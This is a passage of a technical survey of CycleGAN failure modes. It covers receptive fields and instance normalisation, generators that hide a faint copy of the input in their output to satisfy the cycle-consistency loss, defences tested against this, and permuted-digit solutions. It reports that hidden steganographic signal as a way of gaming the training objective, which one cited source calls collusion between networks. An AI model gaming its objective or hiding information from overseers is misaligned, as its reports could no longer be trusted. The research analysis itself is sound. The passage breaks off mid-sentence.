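In the photo-to-label model, some rows extended over the whole image. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues write that this behaviour is "only possible due to" instance normalisation, yet their method freezes the means and standard deviations. *Understanding Convolutional Networks Using Linear Interpreters* (Michelini, 2019), a workshop abstract on the same work, also makes this clear.

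Any link in F between two positions must therefore run through the convolutions, which have a limited reach. The receptive field of an output pixel is the area of the input that can affect it through the convolutions. Its width follows from the list of layers that Zhu and colleagues give for 256 by 256 images:

| Layers | Pixels added to the width | Width so far |
|---|---|---|
| One 7 × 7 layer | 6 | 7 |
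| Two 3 × 3 layers, each halving the resolution | 2 + 4 | 13 |
| Nine residual blocks, with 18 layers of 3 × 3 | 18 × 8 | 157 |
| Two layers, each doubling the resolution | 4 + 2 | 163 |
| One 7 × 7 layer | 6 | 169 |

The calculation starts from a width of one pixel. The residual blocks add the most because they work at a quarter of the full resolution, where neighbouring values are four image pixels apart. A 3 × 3 filter there reaches one value further on each side, which adds eight pixels to the width.

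An output pixel can therefore depend on a square of the input at most 169 pixels wide (165 for some positions), extending 84 pixels in each direction. This square covers about 44 per cent of the picture for a pixel at the centre, but only 11 per cent for a pixel in a corner.

This undermines the explanation at any distance. The convolutions alone can link two positions up to 84 pixels apart horizontally and vertically, and for positions further apart, the entry in a correctly frozen F must be zero. Template creation fits easily within this limit, because most windows are much narrower than 84 pixels. The copy-move finding fits only in part, because texture from an area 50 pixels below the top edge could reach row 134 at most, not every other pixel in the image. A row of F that covers the whole image should not occur.

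The test images may have been smaller than 256 by 256. At 128 by 128, most of the picture would be within reach, but the images were probably larger than that unless the viewer stores enlarged pictures. An uncompressed 128 by 128 picture for every row and column of F would take up about 4.8 GB in total, and the Van Gogh files take up 7.5 GB even when compressed. Perhaps "all other pixels" and "the whole image" are just loose descriptions of a wide area.

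The statistics may also not have been fully frozen when the pictures were made. F would then have kept the term of the true derivative that contains ŷᵢŷⱼ, the product of two pixels' normalised values. An area that stands out strongly has large values of ŷⱼ, so it would appear faintly in almost every row, which resembles the single source area in the ukiyo-e model. The trained models are public, so this conjecture is easy to check by repeating the calculation with frozen statistics. Any non-zero entry more than 84 pixels from the diagonal would then mean that the freezing was done incorrectly.

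*Back-Projection Pipeline* (Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later gave a description of the method that fits the mathematics better, in which F represents local processing and r is a global image created by the non-linear units. Instance normalisation would then show up mainly in the residual, not in distant entries of F.

### What the normalisation statistics carry

The real network uses instance normalisation to pass information across an image. For example, a channel with the values (0, 0, 4, 4) has a mean and standard deviation of 2, so its normalised values are (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the last value rises to 8, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation 3.32, and the third normalised value falls from 1 to 0.30 even though its input is still 4.

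The effect occurs in digital scans of tissue samples, which are often too large to translate in one piece, so researchers cut them into tiles. *Virtualization of tissue staining in digital pathology* (2018) used a method based on CycleGAN to change the apparent stain of such scans, and seams appeared between the tiles. Nearly identical pixels on either side of a seam could come out differently because their tiles had different statistics. Using the same mean and variance for every tile removed the seams.

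Ho, Wu and Wu (2022), in *Ultra-high-resolution unpaired stain transformation via Kernelized Instance Normalization*, measured these statistics inside a CycleGAN, comparing patches up to 5,000 pixels apart. The statistics of distant patches differed greatly, especially in the early layers. Ho, Wu and Wu left out the residual blocks, so the measurements do not cover the middle of the network.

Reviewing earlier work, Carrara (2026) notes in *SWITi* that a wider overlap between tiles does not solve the problem. The overlap gives the convolutions the surroundings they need, but instance normalisation still uses each tile's own mean and standard deviation. Instance normalisation therefore carries information through the network separately from the convolutions, with no limit on distance.

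This route seems poorly suited to moving texture. Apart from its last layer, the CycleGAN generator has 5,248 normalised channels, each with one mean and one standard deviation. Those 10,496 numbers contain a good deal of information about an image, but every position within a channel gets the same shift and scaling. They can adjust colour and contrast everywhere, or push a channel above zero so that a texture the network has learned appears over a wide area. They cannot copy a particular arrangement of pixels from one corner to another.

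According to *Every Pixel Has its Moments* (2024), using one set of normalisation statistics for all the tiles of an image can leave some patches with too much colour and others with too little, so the shared statistics evidently affect colour. In the ukiyo-e model, instance normalisation may therefore help to give the picture a uniform look, but any copying of texture would have to happen in the convolutions.

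The statistics may also matter for label maps in another way. *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* (2025) tested networks that mark out structures in biological images, a task similar to labelling building fronts. With instance normalisation, the predictions depended strongly on tile size and were best when each tile was large enough to have roughly the same feature distribution as the whole image. A photo-to-label network might likewise label the same window differently in a close-up and in a view of the full building, whatever its rows look like.

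### The contrast with super-resolution

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues give a second reason why super-resolution networks lack these strategies. These networks usually train on small patches, for example 48 by 48 pixels, so they cannot learn to use anything further away. The released CycleGAN models, by contrast, were trained on whole images of 256 by 256 pixels.

*Multi-Grid Back-Projection Networks* (2021), a later paper by the same lead author, makes the contrast less sharp. It applied the LinearScope to a super-resolution network that combines several resolutions. The network's filters looked like those of bicubic interpolation in flat areas, but they followed edges for several hundred pixels along hair and fingers. Long-range links therefore also occur outside image-to-image translation. However, these links followed an object that the pixel belonged to, whereas the ukiyo-e model's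 links led to an unrelated part of the photograph.

The filters also depend on the content of the photograph. *Exploring the Low-Pass Filtering Behavior in Image Super-Resolution* (2024) ran RDN, a super-resolution network, on a black image with one white pixel and then moved the pixel. The linear part of the response moved with it and otherwise stayed the same. This is consistent with the finding that EDSR's columns vary from place to place, because every position on a black background has the same surroundings, while the local edges and textures in a photograph switch different ReLUs on and off. The source area in the ukiyo-e model probably also depends on the photograph, and shifting or cropping the photograph would show whether the area moves.

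The network in *Back-Projection Pipeline* is a useful comparison because it has instance normalisation and learned from matched pairs. One version removes raindrops from photographs. In the clean areas, F copied the input almost unchanged, as the designers intended. The residual was large and resembled a mask of the raindrops, where the network had to fill in what was missing. The photo-to-label task gives no similar reason to copy colours, so that model's columns had no peak at the pixel's own position.

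### Are these strategies shortcuts?

Nobody has shown that either strategy makes CycleGAN fail. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues rely on pictures from a few images, which they selected and interpreted themselves. They describe effects as happening "consistently" or "usually" but give no rates. They did not edit a source area or a trigger pixel and rerun the real network. They also did not analyse an untrained generator, which would have shown how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone. The later uses of the method on image networks come from the same group and concern other tasks. There appears to be no independent replication of the CycleGAN findings.

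Template creation is also arguably a reasonable way to do the task. The hand-drawn label maps in this dataset consist of rectangles, so a network that learns to draw rectangles has learned the correct form of the answer, and corners and edges are sensible evidence for where a window begins and ends. Zhu and colleagues judged CycleGAN's results on building fronts to be close in quality to those of pix2pix, which was trained with the matching label maps. However, they judged by eye, which would not reveal a rule that fails only on unusual buildings.

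For template creation, an experiment could use new photographs of building fronts together with correct label maps. For each window, F would identify the pixels whose columns contain the box. The researcher would then make several kinds of edit and run the real network on each:

- remove the window but leave the corner that F picked out;
- place a similar corner on a blank wall;
- make the window taller, or give it an arched top;
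- make changes of the same size at pixels that F did not pick out.

Boxes that remain after the windows are removed would reveal a shortcut, as in the example of the bricked-up window. Boxes on blank walls would also reveal one, provided that real photographs contain similar cases. Shadows, posters and painted imitation windows would be natural cases to try. The last group of edits shows how often the network makes such errors anyway.

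Copy-move needs a different test. The researcher would replace the source area with another texture and run the real network twice, once normally and once with the normalisation means and standard deviations held at their values for the original photograph. The ReLUs could still switch in both runs. If the distant brushwork changes only in the normal run, the normalisation statistics carried the effect. If it changes in both, the convolutions carried at least part of it. Replacing a different area of the same size would show whether the effect depends on the source area in particular.

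Even a clear change in the brushwork would make copy-move a shortcut only if it damaged something the painting was supposed to keep. For example, a river might take on the texture of a hillside, so that people shown only the painting no longer recognise it as water. The researcher could test this by asking people to name the parts of each painting before and after the edit, and checking whether their errors increase with the weight that F gives to the source area.

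## Hidden copies of the input in translated maps

A CycleGAN can also hide a copy of its input in its output, in a form too faint to see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found this in a model that turns aerial photographs into street maps (*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, 2017). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, such as an ordinary picture.

They trained the model for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Here G is again the generator that turns a photograph x into a map, and F is the second generator, which turns the map back into a photograph. (Chu and colleagues use the two letters the other way round.)

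One photograph outside the training set showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey in the map G(x), but the dots were back in their original places in the reconstruction F(G(x)). The same thing happened with nearly every photograph tested, and with models trained on other kinds of images.

### Why an exact reconstruction needs extra data

A street map leaves out roof colours and the positions of trees, so many different photographs share one correct map. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ differ only in their roofs, and that G correctly produces the same map m for both. F can return only one image for m, and the triangle inequality gives

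‖F(m) − x₁‖₁ + ‖F(m) − x₂‖₁ ≥ ‖x₁ − x₂‖₁

The cycle-consistency loss therefore cannot reach zero for both photographs unless G makes the two maps slightly different and F turns that difference back into two different roofs. The loss thus favours a map with extra data over the correct map. The adversarial loss only requires that the discriminator fail to detect the extra data.

A map has plenty of room for a hidden copy of the photograph. A 256 by 256 map contains 196,608 values, each with 256 possible levels. If G could set every value to any of four neighbouring levels without visible effect, the map could hold about 49 kilobytes of hidden data. That is a quarter of the size of the uncompressed photograph, and enough for a good compressed copy.

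A made-up code for the dotted roof shows how the two generators could hide the roof in the map and recover it. Suppose the roof has equal numbers of white pixels, with a brightness of 250, and dot pixels, with a brightness of 20, and the map's grey is 200. G writes 201 for white and 199 for a dot. F subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels, which is 200, from each map pixel, multiplies the difference by 115 and adds 135. The result is 135 + 115 = 250 for white and 135 − 115 = 20 for a dot, so F recovers the roof exactly. Nobody has worked out the code that the real network uses, but this one behaves much as the real one did in the tests.

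### Noise, compression and added trees

Chu and colleagues looked for the signal by applying adaptive histogram equalisation, which stretches the contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image. This revealed a fine pattern in areas of the generated map that had looked empty. A real map from the training data, processed the same way, had no comparable pattern.

They then added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

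V = E[ ‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖₁ ]

The average covered 50 photographs. The noise varied in strength, ε, and in smoothness, σ. A larger σ gives similar noise to pixels that are farther apart. V was almost at its maximum once ε reached 3/256, or three brightness levels out of 256. Once σ reached 2, V fell quickly to its minimum.

Both results fit the made-up code. Multiplying noise of three levels by 115 gives an error of 345 levels, more than the full range from black to white, so stronger noise can hardly make things worse. But smooth noise that adds three levels to a whole area also raises the average of the surroundings by three, so the differences that F relies on stay the same. Most of the information about the photograph therefore seems to be in weak, fine variation rather than in the map's visible roads and blocks.

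Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. JPEG compression makes files smaller by storing fine variation coarsely or dropping it.

A high V does not prove that data is hidden, because a network that merely amplifies fine noise would also score high. The returning dots rule out that explanation for the roof. A second experiment shows more directly that G's faint changes carry information. Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, then made another version with the tree in a different place. The two edits changed the map slightly, by Δ′ and Δ″ respectively. When the researchers added both changes to the original map and ran F on the result, the reconstruction contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts.

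For small changes, F behaves like a linear system:

F(G(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ F(G(x)) + JΔ′ + JΔ″

where J is the Jacobian of F at the map G(x). Chu and colleagues checked that scaling Δ′ or Δ″ up or down changed the reconstruction roughly in proportion. When they added Δ′ to the map of an entirely different photograph, a tree did not always appear, and sometimes there were artefacts. The code for a tree thus depends on the rest of the map, as one would expect if J changes from image to image.

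Δ′ also extended far beyond where they had added the tree, but the tree still came back when they masked out the distant pixels. Instance normalisation might explain the spread, because it passes local changes on to the whole image, but they did not test this.

### Making any photograph from any map

The last experiment left G out. Chu and colleagues chose a target photograph x* and an unrelated map y₀, and searched for a map y* that F would turn into the target:

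y* = arg min ‖F(y) − x*‖

The search started from y₀ and used gradient descent to change the map step by step, moving F's output toward x*. Adding a faint signal to virtually any starting map was enough to bring the output close to x*, and the altered map looked identical to the original.

This is an adversarial attack, which makes tiny changes to a network's input to force a chosen output. The cycle-consistency loss has almost the same form as the search objective, with G(x) in place of y and x in place of x*. Training therefore pushes G to produce adversarial inputs for F. It also adjusts F, which became easier to attack with smaller changes as training went on. This lowers the loss for both generators. Earlier attacks of the same kind on variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, had needed noticeable changes.

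### Why looking at the map misses the copy

Together, the two generators copy the photograph. In the made-up code, G scales the roof's variation down by a factor of 115 and F scales it up by the same factor. In the linear interpreter, G's weight from a roof pixel to the same position in the map would be less than 0.01, which is easy to mistake for zero in a picture of the row. Someone inspecting the output sees a correct grey roof. The reconstruction is also misleading, because it is nearly perfect and so seems to prove that the visible map has kept the content of the scene.

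Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the map is for. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it as collusion between networks and as a way of gaming the objective. They write that the generator hides a blueprint of the photograph instead of learning what the designers intended. That goes beyond what the 2017 experiment showed, because Chu and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the maps. A generator can draw a correct map and add a faint signal to it, which does no harm to a person who only wants to read the map.

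A hidden copy of the input matters when the visible translation is wrong, because the cycle-consistency loss then fails to penalise the error. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) gives an example from a CycleGAN that converts frames of the video game Grand Theft Auto V into label maps. It labelled a car partly as a building and partly as a tree, yet the reverse generator, F, rebuilt the car perfectly. This is a shortcut because the loss is low even though the label map is wrong for an ordinary input.

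### Adding noise during training

The simplest defence that Bashkirova and colleagues tried is to add random noise Δ to the translated image before F receives it:

L_noisy = E[ ‖F(G(x) + Δ) − x‖₁ ]

If the noise is about as strong as the hidden signal, F can no longer recover the signal, and hiding data stops lowering the loss. G could make the signal stronger, but the discriminator would then detect it more easily. The noise was therefore set to the weakest level that removed details such as road texture from the reconstruction. For the game frames and the aerial photographs, this level had a standard deviation of 0.06, or about eight brightness levels.

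Their other defence is a "guess discriminator", which receives a real image and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction. Its task is easier than the ordinary discriminator's, which never receives a real and a generated image of the same scene.

The first measure, for hidden data, is how much the reconstruction error rises when every colour in the generated label map is replaced with the nearest colour that real label maps use. This rounding keeps the visible map but removes faint variation within each area. The second measure, for sensitivity to noise, is the area under the curve of squared error for noise levels from 0 to 0.2. Lower values are better on both measures. Accuracy is averaged over the label categories, and pix2pix is included for comparison.

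| Data and method | Label accuracy | Rise in error after rounding | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game frames, CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 447 |
| Game frames, with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 94 |
| Game frames, with guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 213 |
| Game frames, pix2pix | 40.4% | – | – |
| Aerial photographs, CycleGAN | 23.3% | 21.8 | 251 |
| Aerial photographs, with noise | 24.2% | 12.3 | 222 |
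| Aerial photographs, with guess discriminator | 24.1% | 7.5 | 235 |
| Aerial photographs, pix2pix | 30.1% | – | – |

The rounding test is more convincing than the noise test, since a network trained with noise should tolerate noise better anyway. By the rounding test, both defences removed much of the hidden data, but accuracy rose by less than two percentage points and remained far below that of pix2pix. Hidden data therefore explains little of the accuracy lost in unpaired training. UNIT, another unpaired method, also had low accuracy, with little sign of hidden data. On the game frames its error rose by only 6.4 after rounding, but its label accuracy was 7.5 per cent.

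The evidence for the guess discriminator is also weaker than it appears. The discriminator could not tell a perfect reconstruction from the original, so by itself it does not penalize G for hiding data. Bashkirova and colleagues also cut the weights of the cycle-consistency losses from 10 to between 1 and 2 when they used it, and this change alone may account for much of the improvement. They report that lower weights without a defence made translations of the game frames unreliable, but they give no figures. The weights stayed at 10 for the aerial photographs with noise, so that comparison is cleaner. Even with the guess discriminator, some information about road markings stayed hidden.

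The noise defence takes little computation but requires tuning the noise for each dataset. The signal survives if the noise is too weak, but too much noise also obscures visible detail that F legitimately needs.

Bashkirova and colleagues also trained models to replace one computer-generated actor with another in otherwise identical scenes. Each image has a single correct counterpart, so a model can reconstruct the original exactly without hidden information. The models were still sensitive to noise, and adding noise in training lowered the translation's mean squared error from 32.5 to 22.2. A model must hide information to get a perfect score when the two kinds of image differ in information, but it may also do so when they don't, perhaps because a faint copy is easier to learn than the full translation.

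### Training each generator only on real images

Harley, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Image Disentanglement and Uncooperative Re-Entanglement for High-Fidelity Image-to-Image Translation*, change which network learns from each round trip. An ordinary CycleGAN updates both generators every time. Their method alternates:

1. Translate a real photograph into a map and back, and update only G.
2. Translate a real map into a photograph and back, and update only F.

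When a generator receives a generated image, its weights are frozen, but error signals still pass through it to the other generator. In the made-up code, writing 201 and 199 helps G only if F multiplies small differences by 115. F never trains on G's maps, so its training does not teach it that factor.

Harley and colleagues also add an intended route for the missing information. Part of their network extracts features from the photograph, such as lighting and background, and passes them to F alongside the translated image. Under ordinary training, these features could encode the entire photograph and make the round trip trivial.

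The idea was tested on a minimal problem. Each "photograph" was a pair of random numbers, c and r, and each "map" was a single number with the same distribution as c. The network had to separate r from the pair without seeing r alone. With the new training rule, the correlation between the recovered r and the true one was 0.998. An identical network with ordinary training reached 0.695, and training it longer did not noticeably improve the result.

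In a realistic test, they translated between 7,074 photographs from a headset camera and 1,000 computer renderings of the same face. CycleGAN sometimes changed the expression, for example by turning a closed mouth into a smile, whereas their method kept it. To expose the hidden data, they gave an ordinarily trained network a real photograph and a generated one that looked the same. It rendered the real face with its mouth closed and the generated face with its mouth wide open. Since the two photographs looked the same, the network must have used something in the generated one that wasn't visible.

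The researchers saw no difference between their method and the others on aerial photographs and maps. They compared the results by eye, so they could not tell whether the faint hidden copy of the input was still there.

Harley and colleagues trained for up to 300,000 steps, or about three days on one graphics card, compared with 100,000 steps for CycleGAN on their data. With their method, G can still adapt to the weaknesses of a frozen F. They call this exploitation and suggest that it may explain the remaining flaws in their images. Chu and colleagues kept F fixed while searching for their crafted maps, which shows that a fixed F can be exploited. However, ordinary training had already made that F easier to attack, which the new rule should prevent.

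### Filtering out fine detail

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) describe the problem in *Focus on Content not Noise*. They were producing training data for a network that finds cell nuclei in microscope images. Labelling nuclei by hand is slow, so they drew masks of random ellipses and used a CycleGAN to turn each mask into a realistic microscope image. In one case, the image contained a single visible nucleus, but the second generator rebuilt almost the entire mask from it. An image with missing nuclei still looks real, so the discriminator is unlikely to reject it. The shortcut damages the training data, because the mask labels nuclei that the image does not contain.

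Their remedy uses the discrete cosine transform, the same tool that JPEG compression relies on. It rewrites an image I of N by M pixels as a sum of waves:

C(i, j) = α(i)α(j) Σₓ Σᵧ I(x, y) cos[π(2x + 1)i / 2N] cos[π(2y + 1)j / 2M]

The numbers i and j set how fine the wave is in each direction, C(i, j) is its strength, and α is a scaling factor. Utz and colleagues set the strengths of the highest-frequency 50 per cent of waves to zero, then convert the result back into an image. Only the generator that makes the reconstruction receives the filtered image. The discriminator still receives the unfiltered one, so the generated images do not have to be blurry.

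They trained a segmentation network on the generated images, paired with the reconstructed masks, and tested it on real ones. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detected nuclei that are correct) with recall (the share of real nuclei that the network finds). On 53 varied test images, the filter raised F1 from 68.6 to 74.0 per cent. Precision rose from 74.3 to 94.0, while recall fell from 63.7 to 61.1. Under a stricter rule that required closer overlap between a detection and the real nucleus, F1 rose from 43.3 to 67.4. On a more uniform set of images, where the nuclei were easier to imitate, F1 rose by only two points under the looser rule.

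Replacing the filter with a denoising network gave a similar score under the looser rule (74.7) but a lower one under the stricter rule (62.4). The network also requires more computation and did not remove all of the signal. Adding random noise gave an average F1 of 50.3, with a standard deviation of 37 over three runs. Utz and colleagues suspect that the noise made training unstable.

Even with the filter, some nuclei in the original masks were missing or misplaced in the images, but the reconstructed masks now left them out too, so Utz and colleagues trained on the reconstructed masks. The filter stopped the hidden copy from concealing translation errors but did not correct them. That was enough for making labelled data, where image and label only have to match each other, but would not be enough for producing an image of one particular mask.

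Filtering also removes real fine detail, such as bright spots inside nuclei, from the image that the second generator receives. Producing masks does not require this detail, but other tasks might. A frequency filter cannot remove a coarse signal, either. Harley and colleagues suggest that a well-trained discriminator learns to detect fine patterns, so the generator encodes the signal in larger changes, such as the altered expressions in their face images.

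### Remedies compared on kidney tissue

The same defences produce mixed results in recent medical work. In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) study thin slices of kidney tissue, which pathologists stain to make different structures visible. They had a network that finds glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in tissue stained with PAS. To use it on tissue with other stains, they used a CycleGAN to translate images of that tissue into PAS.

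Two of the other stains are dyes that show many structures, as PAS does. Two are antibody stains, CD68 and CD34, which mark a few specific features. A PAS image does not normally reveal where those markers were, so the generator has to hide that information if the second generator is to restore them. The table gives average F1 scores for finding glomeruli after translation:

| Training method | Dye stains | Antibody stains |
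|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 0.852 | 0.695 |
| Extra image channel | 0.867 | 0.652 |
| Added noise | 0.872 | 0.709 |
| Comparison of segmentations | 0.853 | 0.720 |
| DSA-CycleGAN | 0.856 | 0.730 |

Chu and colleagues proposed the extra channel in 2017 as a separate place for information that the translated image should not contain. It did worse than no remedy on the antibody stains, where it should have helped most. Nisar and colleagues think structures that belonged in the visible image also went into the extra channel, where the segmentation network could not use them.

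Added noise worked best for the dye stains. The researchers suggest that the antibody stains need a stronger hidden signal, which weak noise does not remove. For every stain, they used a noise level of 0.0125, the lowest of the six they tried.

DSA-CycleGAN adds a loss based on a network already trained to segment PAS images. For each of the network's K filters, it takes the average response to each image and compares the distribution of these averages for real PAS images (pₖ) with the distribution for generated ones (p′ₖ):

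DSM = (1/K) Σₖ W(pₖ, p′ₖ)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one distribution must shift to match the other. A faint signal can change the filters' responses even when a person can't see it, so the loss discourages the generator from adding one. Nisar and colleagues apply the loss to translated images, to reconstructions and to PAS images that the generator should leave unchanged. Applied to translated images alone, it did not improve results on the antibody stains (0.694).

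The method needs labelled PAS images to train the segmentation network. Nisar and colleagues also infer the reduction in hidden noise from the segmentation scores, without measuring the noise separately. Networks trained for the same PAS task are used in both the loss and the test, so some of the gain could come from images that happen to suit such networks. Compressing the translated PAS images and translating them back would help to settle this. If DSA-CycleGAN hides less noise, the antibody markers should degrade less than in the ordinary CycleGAN.

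## Digits that change identity while every loss is satisfied

A translation can also be wrong without containing hidden information. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two unpaired collections of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. One collection was upright and the other was rotated by 90 degrees, so the intended mapping only had to rotate each image. CycleGAN and several other methods produced rotated digits, but sometimes changed one digit into another. In one example, the input was a 7 and the output was a different digit.

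Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle Homogeneous Space*, had found the same fault in an even simpler task. Both of their image collections came from MNIST, so CycleGAN only had to leave each image unchanged. When they classified the inputs and outputs with a separate network, they saw that CycleGAN had learned something close to a fixed permutation of the digits, with 2s becoming 6s and 6s becoming 2s.

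The remedies for hidden data remove only faint signals, so they would not correct a visible error such as a 6 where a 2 should be.

### A wrong rule with perfect losses

The simplest example replaces each image with a single number. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let the intended mapping be G(x) = 2x, so the outputs are uniform on [0, 2]. Training is unpaired.

The reversed rule G′(x) = 2 − 2x has the same output distribution as the intended mapping. For any t between 0 and 2, its output is at most t when x is at least 1 − t/2, which has probability t/2. The intended mapping gives the same probability, so even a perfect discriminator could not detect the wrong rule.

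The reversed rule is also invertible. If the second generator is F′(y) = 1 − y/2, then

F′(G′(x)) = 1 − (2 − 2x)/2 = x

and the round trip from y is equally exact. The adversarial and cycle-consistency losses are both as low as they can be, yet the rule is wrong for every input except x = 0.5. Collecting more unpaired numbers would not help.

One known pair would distinguish the intended mapping from the reversed one. If 0.2 should become 0.4, the reversed mapping fails because it gives 1.6. The pair (0.5, 1) would not help, since both mappings satisfy it. The linear interpreter also distinguishes them, giving a weight of 2 and no residual for the intended mapping, but a weight of −2 and a residual of 2 for the reversed one. However, only someone who already knows the intended mapping can tell which is wrong.

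The reversed rule amounts to replacing x with 1 − x and then doubling. The first step is a measure-preserving automorphism, a rearrangement that changes individual items but leaves their distribution unchanged. If x instead follows a bell curve with mean μ, replacing x with 2μ − x is also one. For digits, an automorphism could replace every 2 with a 6 in similar handwriting and every 6 with a 2. Ten digits have 3,628,800 permutations, and each would preserve the distribution if all ten digits were equally common. The digits in MNIST are only roughly equally common, so most permutations would leave a small mismatch that the discriminator could detect.

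### All the exact solutions

Moriakov and colleagues prove that CycleGAN's perfect solutions correspond exactly to these automorphisms. Suppose that G and F have the lowest possible adversarial and cycle-consistency losses, and let φ be any automorphism of the inputs. Then G(φ(x)) and φ⁻¹(F(y)) are also a perfect pair of generators. Since φ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, the outputs of G keep the right distribution too. The round trip is exact because

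φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x

The converse also holds. If G′ and F′ are another perfect pair, then exactly one automorphism turns the first solution into the second, and it is φ(x) = F(G′(x)). The check takes one line:

G(φ(x)) = G(F(G′(x))) = G′(x)

In the number example, φ(x) = (2 − 2x)/2 = 1 − x, as expected. The "principle homogeneous space" in the title (usually spelled "principal") is the mathematical name for a set like this, where every solution can be reached from every other and none has a special position. Nothing in the loss therefore singles out the intended mapping.

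This matters only if automorphisms exist, and they nearly always do. In a finite training set where every image counts equally, any reshuffling of the images is an automorphism. A continuous distribution has infinitely many, because stretches of equal probability can be swapped. An exception would be a collection made up of 70 per cent copies of one circle and 30 per cent copies of one square, because swapping the two shapes would change the percentages.

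A network might be unable to learn an arbitrary reshuffling, so Moriakov and colleagues also look for smooth automorphisms. Suppose an invertible network f generates the images from a list z of Gaussian random numbers. Rotating z leaves its distribution unchanged, so for any rotation T, the rule x → f(T f⁻¹(x)) is a smooth automorphism of the images. They consider this assumption realistic because invertible generators such as Glow produce convincing photographs.

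The swapped digits meet the definition of a shortcut, since the losses are low and the output is wrong for ordinary inputs. The reversed rule is only as easy as the intended one, though the word "shortcut" suggests an easier solution. To detect the fault, a researcher needs the correct output for a few inputs, or a classifier that recognises the content on both sides. The fault appears on any 7, so the test images don't have to be changed to expose it, unlike with the shortcuts that Geirhos and colleagues describe.

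### What an identity loss changes

An identity loss can break such ties, because it adds a penalty for changing the image. Moriakov and colleagues analyse a version that penalises each generator for altering its ordinary input:

α( E[ ‖G(x) − x‖ ] + E[ ‖F(y) − y‖ ] )

where α is the weight of the loss. This differs from the identity loss of Zhu and colleagues, in which each generator receives an image already of the kind it should produce. If L is CycleGAN's total loss with this term included, then for a smooth automorphism φ

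L(G∘φ, φ⁻¹∘F) ≤ max(C, 1) · L(G, F) + 2α E[ ‖φ(x) − x‖ ]

G∘φ means applying φ and then G, and C is the largest factor by which φ⁻¹ can stretch a distance. The inequality bounds how much the loss can rise when a rearranged solution replaces the original. If φ moves images only a little, the rise is small. When the two kinds of image look very different, as with two types of medical scan, even the intended mapping has a large identity loss, and the extra penalty for many rearrangements may be comparatively small. Moriakov and colleagues therefore advise against using CycleGAN to translate between very different kinds of image in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

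In the number example with α = 1, the identity loss is 1 for the intended mapping and 1.67 for the reversed rule, which is within the limit of 2. Zhu and colleagues' version gives 1.25 and 2.08. Both versions favour the intended mapping, but only because it happens to change the input less. An identity loss favours small changes even when they are wrong. If the task were to turn photographs into negatives, with x uniform on [0, 1] and an intended mapping of 1 − x, a network that returned x unchanged would satisfy the adversarial loss, the cycle-consistency loss and either identity loss perfectly.

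Moriakov and colleagues tested the effect on brain scans from the BRATS2015 dataset, translating between T1 and FLAIR MRI scans. The mirror image of a brain is also a plausible brain, so they flipped the network's outputs left to right and measured the loss again. Without an identity loss, the total loss rose only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the accuracy of the FLAIR images, measured as a signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, a roughly sevenfold increase in squared error.

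With an identity loss of weight 10, flipping raised the total loss from 0.46 to 2.31, a clear penalty for the mirror image. The unflipped translations improved by less than one decibel in each direction, and weights of 20 and 40 brought no further gain. The experiment shows that the original losses penalise a flip only weakly. It does not show that CycleGAN learns to flip, because the researchers did the flipping themselves. Their U-Net generators also had skip connections, which make it easy to keep detail in place.

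### Ruling out wrong mappings with labels

Extra information about the images can rule out wrong mappings more directly. Shrestha and Fu (2024), as summarised by Shrestha and colleagues, proposed giving every image in both collections a label, such as the digit it shows, and matching the distributions separately for each label. Upright 7s must then become rotated 7s. An automorphism can cause an error only if it preserves every one of these distributions.

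In the number example, suppose that each x is labeled "low" if it is below 0.5 and "high" otherwise, and that each y has the label of the x it came from. Low values of y then lie between 0 and 1. The reversed rule sends low values of x to between 1 and 2, so it fails. But the labels "near the middle" and "near the ends" would not help, because replacing x with 1 − x leaves each value in the same group. The labels have to divide the images in different enough ways, which is why the method is called diversified distribution matching.

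Labelling every image can be expensive, and for some data nobody knows which labels would be useful. Shrestha and colleagues therefore ask whether one matched pair, called an anchor, can be enough.

### Ruling out wrong mappings with one pair

In the number example, one anchor pair is enough because a continuous, invertible rule can match the distributions in only two ways. With two numbers per image, there are infinitely many ways. For example, points might be spread evenly over a disc, with an intended mapping that leaves them in place. A rule could instead rotate each ring of the disc by its own angle, changing smoothly from ring to ring. The points would remain evenly spread, and if the ring through the anchor did not turn, the rule would fit the anchor pair too.

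Shrestha and colleagues exclude such rules by assuming that the intended mapping is sparse, meaning that each output pixel depends on only a few input pixels. More precisely, for every input pixel there must be a group of output pixels that have that input pixel, and no other, as a shared influence. A rotation by 90 degrees satisfies this easily, since each output pixel depends on exactly one input pixel. They then look for the mapping g that solves

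minimise E[ ‖J(x)‖₀ ], with g(x₁) = y₁

where J is the Jacobian of g, the double bars with a subscript 0 count its non-zero entries, and (x₁, y₁) is the anchor. The mapping must also be invertible and match the output distribution. On the disc, leaving the points alone gives a Jacobian with two non-zero entries, whereas turning the rings gives one with four, so the count favours the intended mapping.

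They prove that any solution equals the intended mapping almost everywhere, with probability one over the choice of anchor. The theorem also needs a technical condition, which ensures that the training data vary enough for the pattern of dependence to show. The proof has three steps:

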